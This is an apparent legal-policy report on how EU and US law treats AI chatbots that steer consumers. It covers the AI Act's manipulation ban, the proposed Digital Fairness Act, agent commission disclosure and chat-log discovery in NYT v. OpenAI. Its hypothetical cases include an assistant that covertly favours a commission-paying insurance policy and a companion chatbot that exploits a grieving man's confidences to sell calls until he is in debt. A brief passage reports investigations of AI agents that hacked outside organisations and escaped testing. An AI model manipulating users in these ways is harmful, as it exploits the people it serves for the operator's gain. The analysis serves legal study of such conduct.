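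The CJEU could disagree with paragraph 91, and a lawyer might argue that the paragraph deprives the words "group of persons" of much of their purpose. The operator's lawyer would answer that some harms do fall on groups as such, like the Commission's example of deepfakes that harm people who share the victim's ethnicity or gender. Consumer law also has a lower threshold, which reduces the need to stretch the AI Act to cover small overpayments. Under the current guidance, an argument that adds up €14 losses across buyers would probably fail.

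Adding up one person's losses over time is more promising, because it can make the individual effect material. Paragraph 92 refers to the cumulative effects of several actions and suggests that brief, reversible effects may matter more when they are frequent. The Act's preamble also mentions harms that accumulate over time, but in a passage about exploiting vulnerable people. Losses on travel insurance add up to little, since someone who buys it twice a year loses €28. But an assistant that does a household's weekly shopping and wastes €14 each time costs it €728 a year. A well-paid couple might not notice that loss, but it could well be significant for a family that has trouble paying for heating.

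The product matters as much as the number of purchases. Suppose policy A excluded heart conditions and policy B covered them, and the assistant steered a traveller with a heart condition towards A without mentioning the difference. Everything the assistant said could be true, but the traveller might face a ruinous hospital bill abroad. Most such travellers would come home without needing treatment, so the operator would dispute that harm was "reasonably likely". The Commission doesn't give a minimum probability. In paragraph 94 it asks instead whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took steps to prevent it. An operator would find that difficult to answer if its assistant knew about the heart condition.

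### A companion chatbot and a grieving user

The following case is much closer to the centre of the ban. A man whose wife has recently died talks every night to a companion chatbot, whose operator sells voice calls by the minute. He tells it that evenings are the hardest and that the calls help him sleep. The chatbot reminds him of this whenever he sounds worst, and adds that a call is available now. Nothing it tells him is false, and over eight months he spends €11,000, €4,000 of it borrowed.

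An authority could call this a purposefully manipulative technique, since the system uses what he has confided to choose the moment when he is least able to refuse. In paragraph 82, the European Commission refers to a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements, pushing them into significantly harmful financial decisions. In paragraph 88, it describes a companionship app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour. The authority could also judge the distortion from this man's position instead of an average user's.

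Harm is the easiest part to prove here. The losses are large and have built up over months, and debt is hard to reverse. According to the guidelines, financial and psychological harm can also compound each other, as they would if the debt made his distress worse. His bank statements would prove the payments even if nobody had kept the chats.

The operator would still have defences. Paragraph 134 protects a companion that is appealing and engaging without fostering unhealthy dependency, and paragraph 96 excludes harm from outside factors that a company could not foresee or control. The man was grieving before he opened the app, and perhaps the calls did comfort him. But he had told the chatbot about his grief, and the operator could see how much he was spending. If the operator set no spending limit and never checked how its chatbot affected heavy users, it would have trouble showing that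 it had taken reasonable precautions.

Proving the technique would be harder than proving the loss. An authority would need his saved messages, his testimony or tests of the system. The AI Act's logging duties mainly cover high-risk systems. If the records showed only that he liked the calls and bought a lot of them, the operator might win.

### What the ban on exploiting vulnerability adds

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or their particular social or economic position. The ban also requires material distortion and significant harm, but not a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The authority doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains in paragraph 113 of its guidelines that vulnerable people may already be less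 able to make one.

That makes (b) well suited to steering with true statements, because the authority doesn't have to decide whether accurate sales talk is deceptive. Suppose an assistant learns that its oldest users rarely compare prices, and it uses warm and accurate descriptions to sell them insurance they don't need. Paragraph 117 includes the example of a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them unnecessary insurance, which may lead to significant loss of savings. It also mentions AI-enabled pricing that makes people on lower incomes pay more for the same cover.

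That last example resembles the choice between A and B, but the Commission refers to a "significant financial burden" that leaves people exposed to shocks. A loss too small to count for someone with savings may count for someone in poverty, because the guidelines treat vulnerability as one factor in how serious a harm is. Even so, a single €14 overpayment would rarely be enough to fall within the ban.

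Point (b) protects only defined groups. Paragraph 109 excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, so loneliness alone would not bring the grieving man under (b). He might be covered if he had a long-term mental impairment that amounted to a disability. Over-indebtedness can also count as a specific economic situation. Oddly, this means the chatbot could fall under (a) by pushing him into debt and then under (b) by exploiting that debt.

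Point (b) also doesn't cover ordinary customer profiling. In paragraph 111 the Commission excludes targeting based on characteristics such as phone model, city size or how much someone travels, unless these correlate with membership of a vulnerable group. A travel assistant that steers frequent flyers towards expensive cover would therefore have to be judged under (a). Where both prohibitions seem to fit, the choice under paragraph 125 depends on whether the system targets a protected group or would work on anyone.

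### Is the ban too narrow?

The ban was much narrower in the Commission's 2021 draft, which covered only subliminal techniques used to distort behaviour, and only physical or psychological harm. That year the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the harm requirement created loopholes. They pointed out that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to cross a threshold, and that the draft considered harm to individuals but overlooked collective harm.

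Lawmakers addressed part of the scholars' objection. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The final text also covers unintended distorting effects, financial harm and harm to groups. But it requires the harm to be significant, and paragraph 91 of the guidelines restores much of the focus on individuals. The objection still applies to the 20,000 people who each overpay by €14.

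Others object that the ban depends on the wrong kind of harm. In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), Matija Franklin and colleagues argued for considering harm to people's time and to their right to an unmanipulated opinion. On that view, version two wrongs the user even if A and B cost the same. This matches what many people would object to in a secretly biased adviser. But it would also broaden the ban enormously, since almost every advertiser tries to change people's opinions. The highest fines in the AI Act would then depend on an injury that nobody knows how to measure.

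A more modest proposal is to define manipulation separately from harm. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which the Commission cites, Micah Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. An assistant with secret instructions to favour A would probably qualify. This definition could support a duty to disclose or a smaller fine, and the outright ban could be kept for cases of serious harm. The definition would still need a workable test of what a system is "pursuing".

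The usual defence of the harm threshold is that Article 5 outlaws a small set of very damaging practices, while the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers everyday selling and doesn't require proof of loss. That is a good reply for version one, which the Directive probably prohibits. But in version two, where the commission is disclosed, the authority has to rely on the Directive's general clause, which no court has applied to this kind of framing.

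Lawmakers have since written an Article 5 ban without a harm threshold. The new prohibition on "nudification", whose text Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and an authority doesn't have to show that the images harmed anyone. The comparison with steering is limited, because making an intimate image without consent is a serious wrong in practically every case, whereas the effects of steering range from the choice of a novel to the loss of someone's savings.

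### Enforcement since August 2026

The manipulation ban has applied since February 2025, but enforcement of the AI Act's prohibitions began only on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* recorded no formal action over any prohibited practice as of April 2026, and noted that national authorities would not be able to check compliance or impose fines until August. The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement.

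A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or, if its worldwide annual turnover exceeds €500 million, up to 7% of that turnover. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority, even if the system didn't affect them. If a case involves more than one country, the Commission may have to decide whether the practice is prohibited, under a procedure meant to keep interpretation of the ban consistent across countries. The Act doesn't provide compensation, so the grieving man would have to seek his money back under other laws.

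Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in 2026, added two prohibitions to Article 5 without relaxing the ban on manipulation. The additions apply from December 2 and cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, concludes that the reform as a whole weakens the Act, and criticises the fact that companies can still export systems that are illegal to use inside the EU.

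The Commission hasn't updated its guidance on manipulation to address any of this. In October 2026 it still referred companies to the 2025 guidelines on its AI Act page. It is consulting on new draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, but these concern the bans on intimate images and abuse material, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). An operator that wants to know whether small losses add up still has only paragraphs 91 and 92 to consult.

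The first big investigations under the Act concern AI agents that hacked outside organisations, rather than manipulation. On September 1 the EU asked dozens of companies for information after a series of AI incidents, as reported in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this investigation as the Act's first enforcement test. The cases depend on whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, so they won't give authorities guidance on how to treat a chatbot that says only true things about insurance.

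## The proposed Digital Fairness Act: what would change for chatbots

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, which would ban manipulative online design by any trader. Authorities would not have to show that the trader runs a platform, as they must under the Digital Services Act, or that the design caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, as they must under the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal and may change any part of it.

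### A directive becomes a regulation

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. It would keep the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist, so courts would presumably still apply Compass Banca. It would also add a chapter on "digital fairness", with rules on dark patterns, influencers, personalisation, addictive design and other subjects. Any breach of that chapter would be an unfair practice in itself.

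The Commission's reasons come largely from its 2024 Fitness Check, which examined how three consumer directives had worked from 2017 to 2023. The Fitness Check found that the directives' broad principles still served a varied market, but that the rules had gaps and countries interpreted them differently. The Commission also wants a regulation because it plans to enforce some of the rules itself, which it can do only if they apply directly.

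The impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Before the proposal, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the consumer federation BEUC, put the annual financial harm from unfair digital practices at at least €7.9 billion. Both figures cover digital markets in general, so neither measures the harm from chatbot steering.

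### Is a conversation an "interface"?

Under Article 10(1), a trader could not design, organise or run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this wording closely follows the design rule in the Digital Services Act, but would bind every trader with an online interface and close the gap that the earlier Act left for consumer sales. Article 10 would therefore cover a standalone insurance assistant. The Commission plans to delete a separate rule on distance sales of financial services because Article 10 would absorb it.

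If "interface" means the same in the Digital Fairness Act as in the Digital Services Act, the dispute over whether an assistant's answers are part of the interface will carry over. The authority's best argument would again rest on the operator's standing instructions.

In May, the DSA Observatory's paper *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommended extending the legal definition of commercial practices to "digital commercial practices", so that it would cover designs and all influences on users. That wording would fit a conversation better than a rule about interfaces does.

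Article 10 would also hold a chatbot to a stricter rule than a person. A shop assistant who describes two suitcases in a lopsided way uses no online interface, so only the older rules apply. The Commission says it wants consumers to have the same protection online as offline, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). One possible defence of the difference is that a chatbot operator can test a sales technique on thousands of users and then use it on millions, which no shop assistant can do.

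### Ten banned designs, and more to come

A new part of the blacklist would ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) gives the example of free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions.

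A chatbot could repeatedly try to reverse a user's decision. For example, a user says she will take policy B, and the assistant brings up policy A's good points and asks whether she is sure. When she says yes, it asks again. Even if every sentence were true, the authority would not have to prove that she felt pressured or changed her mind. It would be hard to decide how many attempts are too many and whether answering a hesitant user's doubts counts as an attempt.

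In the press release *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe objects that this entry could cover reminders to turn on extra login security. The objection is reasonable, and lawmakers could meet it by limiting the ban to prompts that serve the trader's commercial interest.

Article 10(3) would let the Commission add designs to the new list, or change those already on it, by delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself under powers given by Parliament and the Council. At present only the legislature can change the blacklist. The Commission might use the new power to ban paid recommendations by chatbots that hide the payment. Banning unequal enthusiasm would be harder, because EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and such a ban would make much ordinary selling illegal.

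Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's proposed power to update blacklist entries but want it to cover the whole list, including offline practices. This matters for chatbots too, because the existing entries on paid editorial content and paid search ranking fit an assistant's answers imperfectly, and the Commission could not update them under the power as drafted.

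### Personal data and vulnerable users

Article 12 would prohibit advertisements targeted by profiling if the trader uses sensitive data, such as information about health, or knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. This could apply to an assistant that learns of a user's heart condition and uses it to promote an insurance policy that pays commission. But the user may want the assistant to take the condition into account, since a policy that excludes it would be useless to them. A court would have to decide when a tailored answer becomes a targeted advertisement, weighing the commission as evidence of advertising against the fact that the user asked the question.

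Article 12 doesn't cover most of what makes an assistant persuasive. In the book-buying experiment, personalisation meant connecting a book to the user's tastes, which are not sensitive data. The impact assessment's preferred option included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it. Article 13 restricts harmful personalised prices for minors and vulnerable people, but it would not help the insurance buyer, because everyone pays €62 for policy A.

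The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. Alongside disability, age and credulity, Article 5(3) lists "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That would plausibly include the recently widowed man who spent €11,000 on calls to a companion chatbot. Article 3(3) would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, so an authority could also challenge the techniques that kept him talking. The words "of such gravity" would probably exclude someone who is tired or a little lonely, although Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion and loneliness also change how people respond to commercial pressure.

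Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch for addictive features, which under Article 17 include certain AI interactions. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred letting consumers opt in. She also worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence to a charge of manipulation. An off switch shouldn't excuse a companion app that times its sales messages to a grieving user's worst evenings.

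### When the assistant does the buying

The strictest new rule on commissions applies to AI agents. The proposal defines an "automated system" as software that can, without human intervention, take actions and make decisions that have legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract. In 2025, the consumer-law scholar Christoph Busch argued that the Act would risk being outdated on arrival if it did not cover AI agents (reported in Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*).

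Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains how Article 26 would work. When people first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet criteria they set, such as a price above a limit. They could change this setting at any time. Whatever the setting, if the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, Article 26(4)(b) would require the agent to disclose this and ask for confirmation.

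Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not protect the insurance buyer. Suppose instead that A and B are suitcases of equal quality, with the prices and the commission on A unchanged, and a user tells an agent to buy one without asking for confirmation. The agent could buy B without asking, but before buying A it would have to disclose the commission and wait for an answer. This gives the operator a commercial reason to give up commissions, because customers who want an agent to act alone will find the interruptions annoying. A "Sponsored" label gives the operator much less reason to do so.

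The rule still leaves room for steering. The agent must disclose that someone pays for A, but apparently not that B costs €14 less, so it could propose only A and get confirmation from a user who has never heard of B. It might also truthfully reassure the user that many shops pay commission. Article 29, which bans conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter, could apply if this reassurance made the disclosure ineffective.

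An operator might avoid Article 26 by removing the agent's ability to buy. A chatbot that recommends suitcase A and links to the shop probably isn't an automated system, because it takes no action with legal effects for the user. But the influence comes from the recommendation. The assistants in the book-buying experiment influenced participants even though the participants made every choice themselves.

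### The two insurance answers under the new text

| What the assistant does | Present EU consumer law | What the proposal would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns that claims take 30 days for B alone | Probably misleading | A second ground, under Article 10 |
| Describes A at length and B in one line, and hides the commission | Arguably a misleading omission | A ban on manipulation, if conversation is part of the interface |
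| Does the same after disclosing the commission and the equal cover | Only the general clause is left | A similar test without professional diligence |
| Keeps asking a user who chose B to reconsider | Aggressive only if it amounts to pressure | Possibly unlawful in all circumstances |

The largest change would be for lopsided descriptions that come with full disclosure. The authority would no longer have to say what professional diligence requires of an AI adviser and could assess the effect on consumers directly.

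Proving that effect would still be hard. Under the current Directive, materially distorting someone's behaviour means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. If the regulation keeps this definition, the operator will say that a buyer who knows both prices, the commission and that the cover is equal is about as well informed as anyone buying travel insurance.

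The authority might therefore prefer to argue that the assistant manipulates people, which in the ordinary sense doesn't require hiding anything. But the word "otherwise" in Article 10(1) suggests that manipulation is itself a way of materially distorting behaviour, so a court could still require proof of distortion. It could also require the authority to meet the Compass Banca standard. An operator that disclosed everything and stayed enthusiastic about A would have a fair chance of winning.

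### Proof, investigations and fines

The proposal does less about proof. The Commission's list of new subjects omits record keeping and the burden of proof, although *Position Paper DFA* (2025), from the Portuguese consumer group DECO, had asked for changes to the burden. An authority would presumably still have to show what the insurance assistant told people.

Investigators would need less evidence from users' chats to enforce some of the new rules. They could check compliance with Article 26 by giving an agent a shopping task and seeing whether it disclosed the payment and asked for confirmation. For Article 10, the operator's instructions and sales tests could show how it ran the interface and the interface's likely effect.

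A companion proposal, COM(2026) 1120, would rewrite the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, which governs joint work by national consumer authorities. The Commission now coordinates this work but can't enforce the rules itself. The proposal would let it investigate companies directly and fine them up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. It would also require non-EU companies to appoint a legal representative in the EU to cooperate with authorities, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

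The Commission would have these powers only over "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". The present regulation defines these as conduct harming consumers in at least two-thirds of member states that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the threshold stays the same, a general chatbot used across Europe could meet it, but an insurance assistant operating only in Italy could not. National authorities would handle smaller cases. In coordinated cases, the maximum national fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable.

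### Does the EU need another law?

The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission during its consultation, before it published its text, that existing law already addresses these harms. After the proposal came out, retail associations asked for effective enforcement and for new rules only where there are genuine gaps, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). CCIA Europe adds that consumer, data protection and market surveillance authorities would all oversee chatbots and agents under different laws and might reach inconsistent decisions.

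The companies are largely right about the 30-day warning, which the present Directive probably prohibits. Their argument is weaker for an adviser that discloses everything and still steers users, or for an agent that buys whatever earns its provider money. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. That is a good argument for a blacklist but a weaker one for Article 10(1), where terms such as "manipulate" would probably need as much litigation as the general clause.

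CCIA Europe also objects that companies would have to foresee misfortunes such as addiction and financial distress, which might lead them to monitor users more closely. Under Articles 12 and 13, traders don't have to process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable, but those articles cover only advertising and pricing. The privacy concern is serious for a website that has to infer distress from clicks, but less serious for a chatbot when the user has already disclosed a misfortune, such as his wife's death.

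Sibony and colleagues call the Digital Fairness Act's title a misnomer because the Act would govern selling in shops as well as online. They suggest "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" instead. They also say that the Act's treatment of AI agents and price personalisation needs further study, including whether it respects technological neutrality, the principle that similar conduct should face similar rules whatever technology a trader uses. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, consider the Act an important adaptation to changing digital markets, provided that authorities enforce it consistently.

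Once Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it enters into force, companies would have 12 months before the rules apply. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes this as short for a law that could require companies to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet. Legislators could spare chatbot operators and authorities one dispute by adding a sentence to the preamble to clarify whether an "interface" includes the answers a system generates.

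## New York Times v. OpenAI: who keeps chat records and who can obtain them

The proposed Digital Fairness Act wouldn't oblige an operator to keep its assistant's conversations. Proof of steering will therefore depend on what companies keep for their own reasons and who can make them hand it over. The biggest court fight over chat records so far is a copyright case that the New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. The Times claimed that OpenAI had copied its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. ChatGPT's stored conversations, which the parties call output logs, could show how often users received copied text.

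### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve its chat logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still hadn't said whether it would preserve any of this data without an order, and the publishers had sent the court figures suggesting the deletions were significant. On May 13, Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

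Three days later Wang declined to reconsider. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the publishers' demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy commitments to users. At a hearing on May 27, the judge said the order was "not forever" and the data wouldn't become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). She also confirmed the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

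District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he reasoned that some users may delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving chats would show less copying than occurred. A steering case could have a similar problem, because people may be quickest to delete conversations about illness or debt, where an assistant might have unusual influence.

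The preservation order lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) records the parties' agreement to end it as of September 26. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named, mostly those of news sites.

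### Twenty million conversations

Preserving chats is separate from handing them over. In July 2025 the publishers asked OpenAI for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other private details removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

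On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat records. She found that OpenAI hadn't explained why removing identifying details and applying the court's existing limits on the parties' use of evidence would not protect users. She also cited a California case where the court had ordered Anthropic to hand over a full sample of five million records. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* objects that Anthropic had been willing to produce those records, so the case set no precedent.

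Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises his reasons. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily. Nothing required the judge to choose the least burdensome method of disclosure. Conversations that contained no copied material were still relevant because they might support OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was lawful.

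That last point would matter as much to a regulator investigating the insurance assistant. If the operator searched its own logs and produced only the chats that mention slow claims, the regulator could not tell how often the assistant had compared the two policies fairly.

In a motion for sanctions filed on July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) said the logs OpenAI first produced under the order, in December, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

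The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that 17 media organisations are behind the July sanctions motion. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of consumer conversations after the Times sued and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They say OpenAI then had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because it had let the originals disappear, despite the preservation order. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't readily search its logs while it held a searchable set of 78 million conversations. OpenAI says this set came from the same pool as the sample. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company called the motion an "end run around proving their case". No ruling on the motion was known by early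 December.

The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all the logs of its API, the service through which other companies build products on its models. A shopping assistant, such as a travel company's, might well run on such a service. If the allegation is correct, even a huge case against the model's developer would recover almost no record of what the assistant told its users.

### What companies normally keep

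The table gives the usual retention periods under policies from 2025. Companies can change these policies, and they keep some conversations longer for legal or security reasons.

| Service | How long the provider keeps conversations |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrator chooses, then up to 30 days after deletion |
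| OpenAI's API | Usually 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | Not at all |
| Google's Gemini app | 18 months by default, though users can change this |
| Anthropic's Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, but up to five years if the user allows training |

Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep them for 30 days and Google for 72 hours. An investigator who acts within that time might still save them, but this is hardly practical when users don't know that anything went wrong.

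A zero-retention agreement covers only the model developer's copy of a conversation. The company that runs the assistant can still store every conversation on its own servers, so an investigator should ask both companies.

Some models run entirely on the user's phone or computer, so the conversation may never reach a company. A shopping assistant of this kind would still have to fetch current prices from a server. That server might record which products it returned and in what order, but it would have no record that the assistant then described policy B in one flat sentence.

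### What survives without a transcript

An operator that stores no chats still produces other records in running its business.

| Record | What it could show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System instructions | Whether the operator told the assistant to favour A | Whether the assistant obeyed |
| Model version and settings | Which system wrote the answers on a given date | What it wrote to a particular user |
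| Training and ranking data | Whether the operator rewarded sales, or ranked products by commission | How far this shaped any one answer |
| Sales and commission records | How many people bought A and what the operator earned | How many would have bought A anyway |
| Internal experiments | Whether a change in wording sold more of A | Whether the result holds for other users and dates |
| Users' own copies | The exact words one person read | Whether other people read the same thing |

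Sales records are the most likely to exist, because the insurer needs them to pay the commission. Internal experiments are probably the most valuable. They can help prove materiality, as Kraft's surveys did, and a comparison of two sets of instructions might also show the size of the effect.

An investigator who has both the operator's instructions and the model version can run the assistant again and test it instead of reading its logs. But an operator may overwrite its instructions every week, and a developer may retire the model before anyone complains.

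Screenshots and exported chats are the only records here that contain the actual conversation. They are a biased sample, because people who save a chat about travel insurance are probably more careful or suspicious than most.

### Laws that require records and laws that discourage them

The AI Act requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not an assistant that recommends travel cover or suitcases. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires a record of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, which may not cover every word of a conversation.

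Financial law can be much stricter. The EU's rules on investment services require firms to record phone calls and electronic messages that are meant to lead to a client's trade, and to keep them for five years. This is a precedent for recording sales talk, in a market where a single conversation can cost someone a large part of their savings. No similar rule covers shopping assistants in general.

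The GDPR, by contrast, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who used this principle to criticize OpenAI. He argued that if the company really cared about privacy, it wouldn't be collecting all this data.

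Under the GDPR, a company may keep chat logs to meet a legal duty or, within limits, to defend itself against claims. But an operator that deletes every chat when the window closes can describe this as good privacy practice, often correctly.

The GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, usually within a month of asking. This covers what a user typed, and probably much of what the assistant wrote in response to that person's circumstances. A generic description of policy A is less certain to count as the user's data. The right applies only to data the company still has, so a user who learns about the commission a year later may receive only an account name and a purchase date.

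### When losing evidence has a price

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. It applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve information for a lawsuit it is in or should expect, and the lost information cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair that harm. Only if the party is shown to have intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence can the court presume that the lost information was unfavourable, instruct the jury to do so, or decide the case against that party.

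An operator that never recorded conversations and had no reason to expect a lawsuit hasn't lost anything it had a duty to keep, so it may face no penalty. A competitor that kept better records, storing chats for 90 days, could be in much more trouble if it carelessly let its system delete a batch after receiving a complaint.

The duty to preserve evidence can still apply to an operator that records nothing. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to start keeping data that its server had held only briefly in memory, but didn't punish the site for failing to keep it earlier. A court could similarly order an assistant's operator to record future chats, but by then the operator would know it was under scrutiny and could have rewritten the assistant's instructions.

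### Powers to demand what exists

The FTC can obtain more information than an ordinary customer can. When it investigates possible deception or unfairness, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony. If the company refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies about their companion chatbots, asking among other things how they made money from users' engagement. A study of shopping assistants could ask similar questions about commissions and recommendations.

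In Europe, consumer authorities can demand documents and data from traders and make test purchases under a false name. The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over the largest platforms and search engines, which now include ChatGPT's search function. The Commission can inspect premises, demand explanations of algorithms and order a company to retain documents. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep internal documents and data about the Grok chatbot until the end of the year. A similar order early in an investigation would stop an operator from overwriting its assistant's instructions to favour A.

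Authorities enforcing the AI Act's manipulation ban can also demand technical documents and information about how a system works. They have wider access to the training data of high-risk systems and, under stricter conditions, to source code. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself. But a regulator must choose to investigate before using any of these powers, and it cannot use them to recover conversations that nobody stored.

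Private claimants have fewer ways to obtain chat records in the EU, where courts mostly don't allow the broad exchange of documents that yielded the 20 million ChatGPT logs. For small losses, the best route is probably the 2020 directive on representative actions, which lets a consumer organisation sue on behalf of many people. If the organisation presents the evidence reasonably available to it and identifies further evidence that the trader controls, the court can order the trader to disclose that further evidence.

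### Why the new product liability rules miss the €14

The EU's new Product Liability Directive seems at first to solve the problem of proof. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective.

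A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. An operator with no transcripts wouldn't automatically trigger the first, because it can't disclose evidence it doesn't have. The second could help a claimant more.

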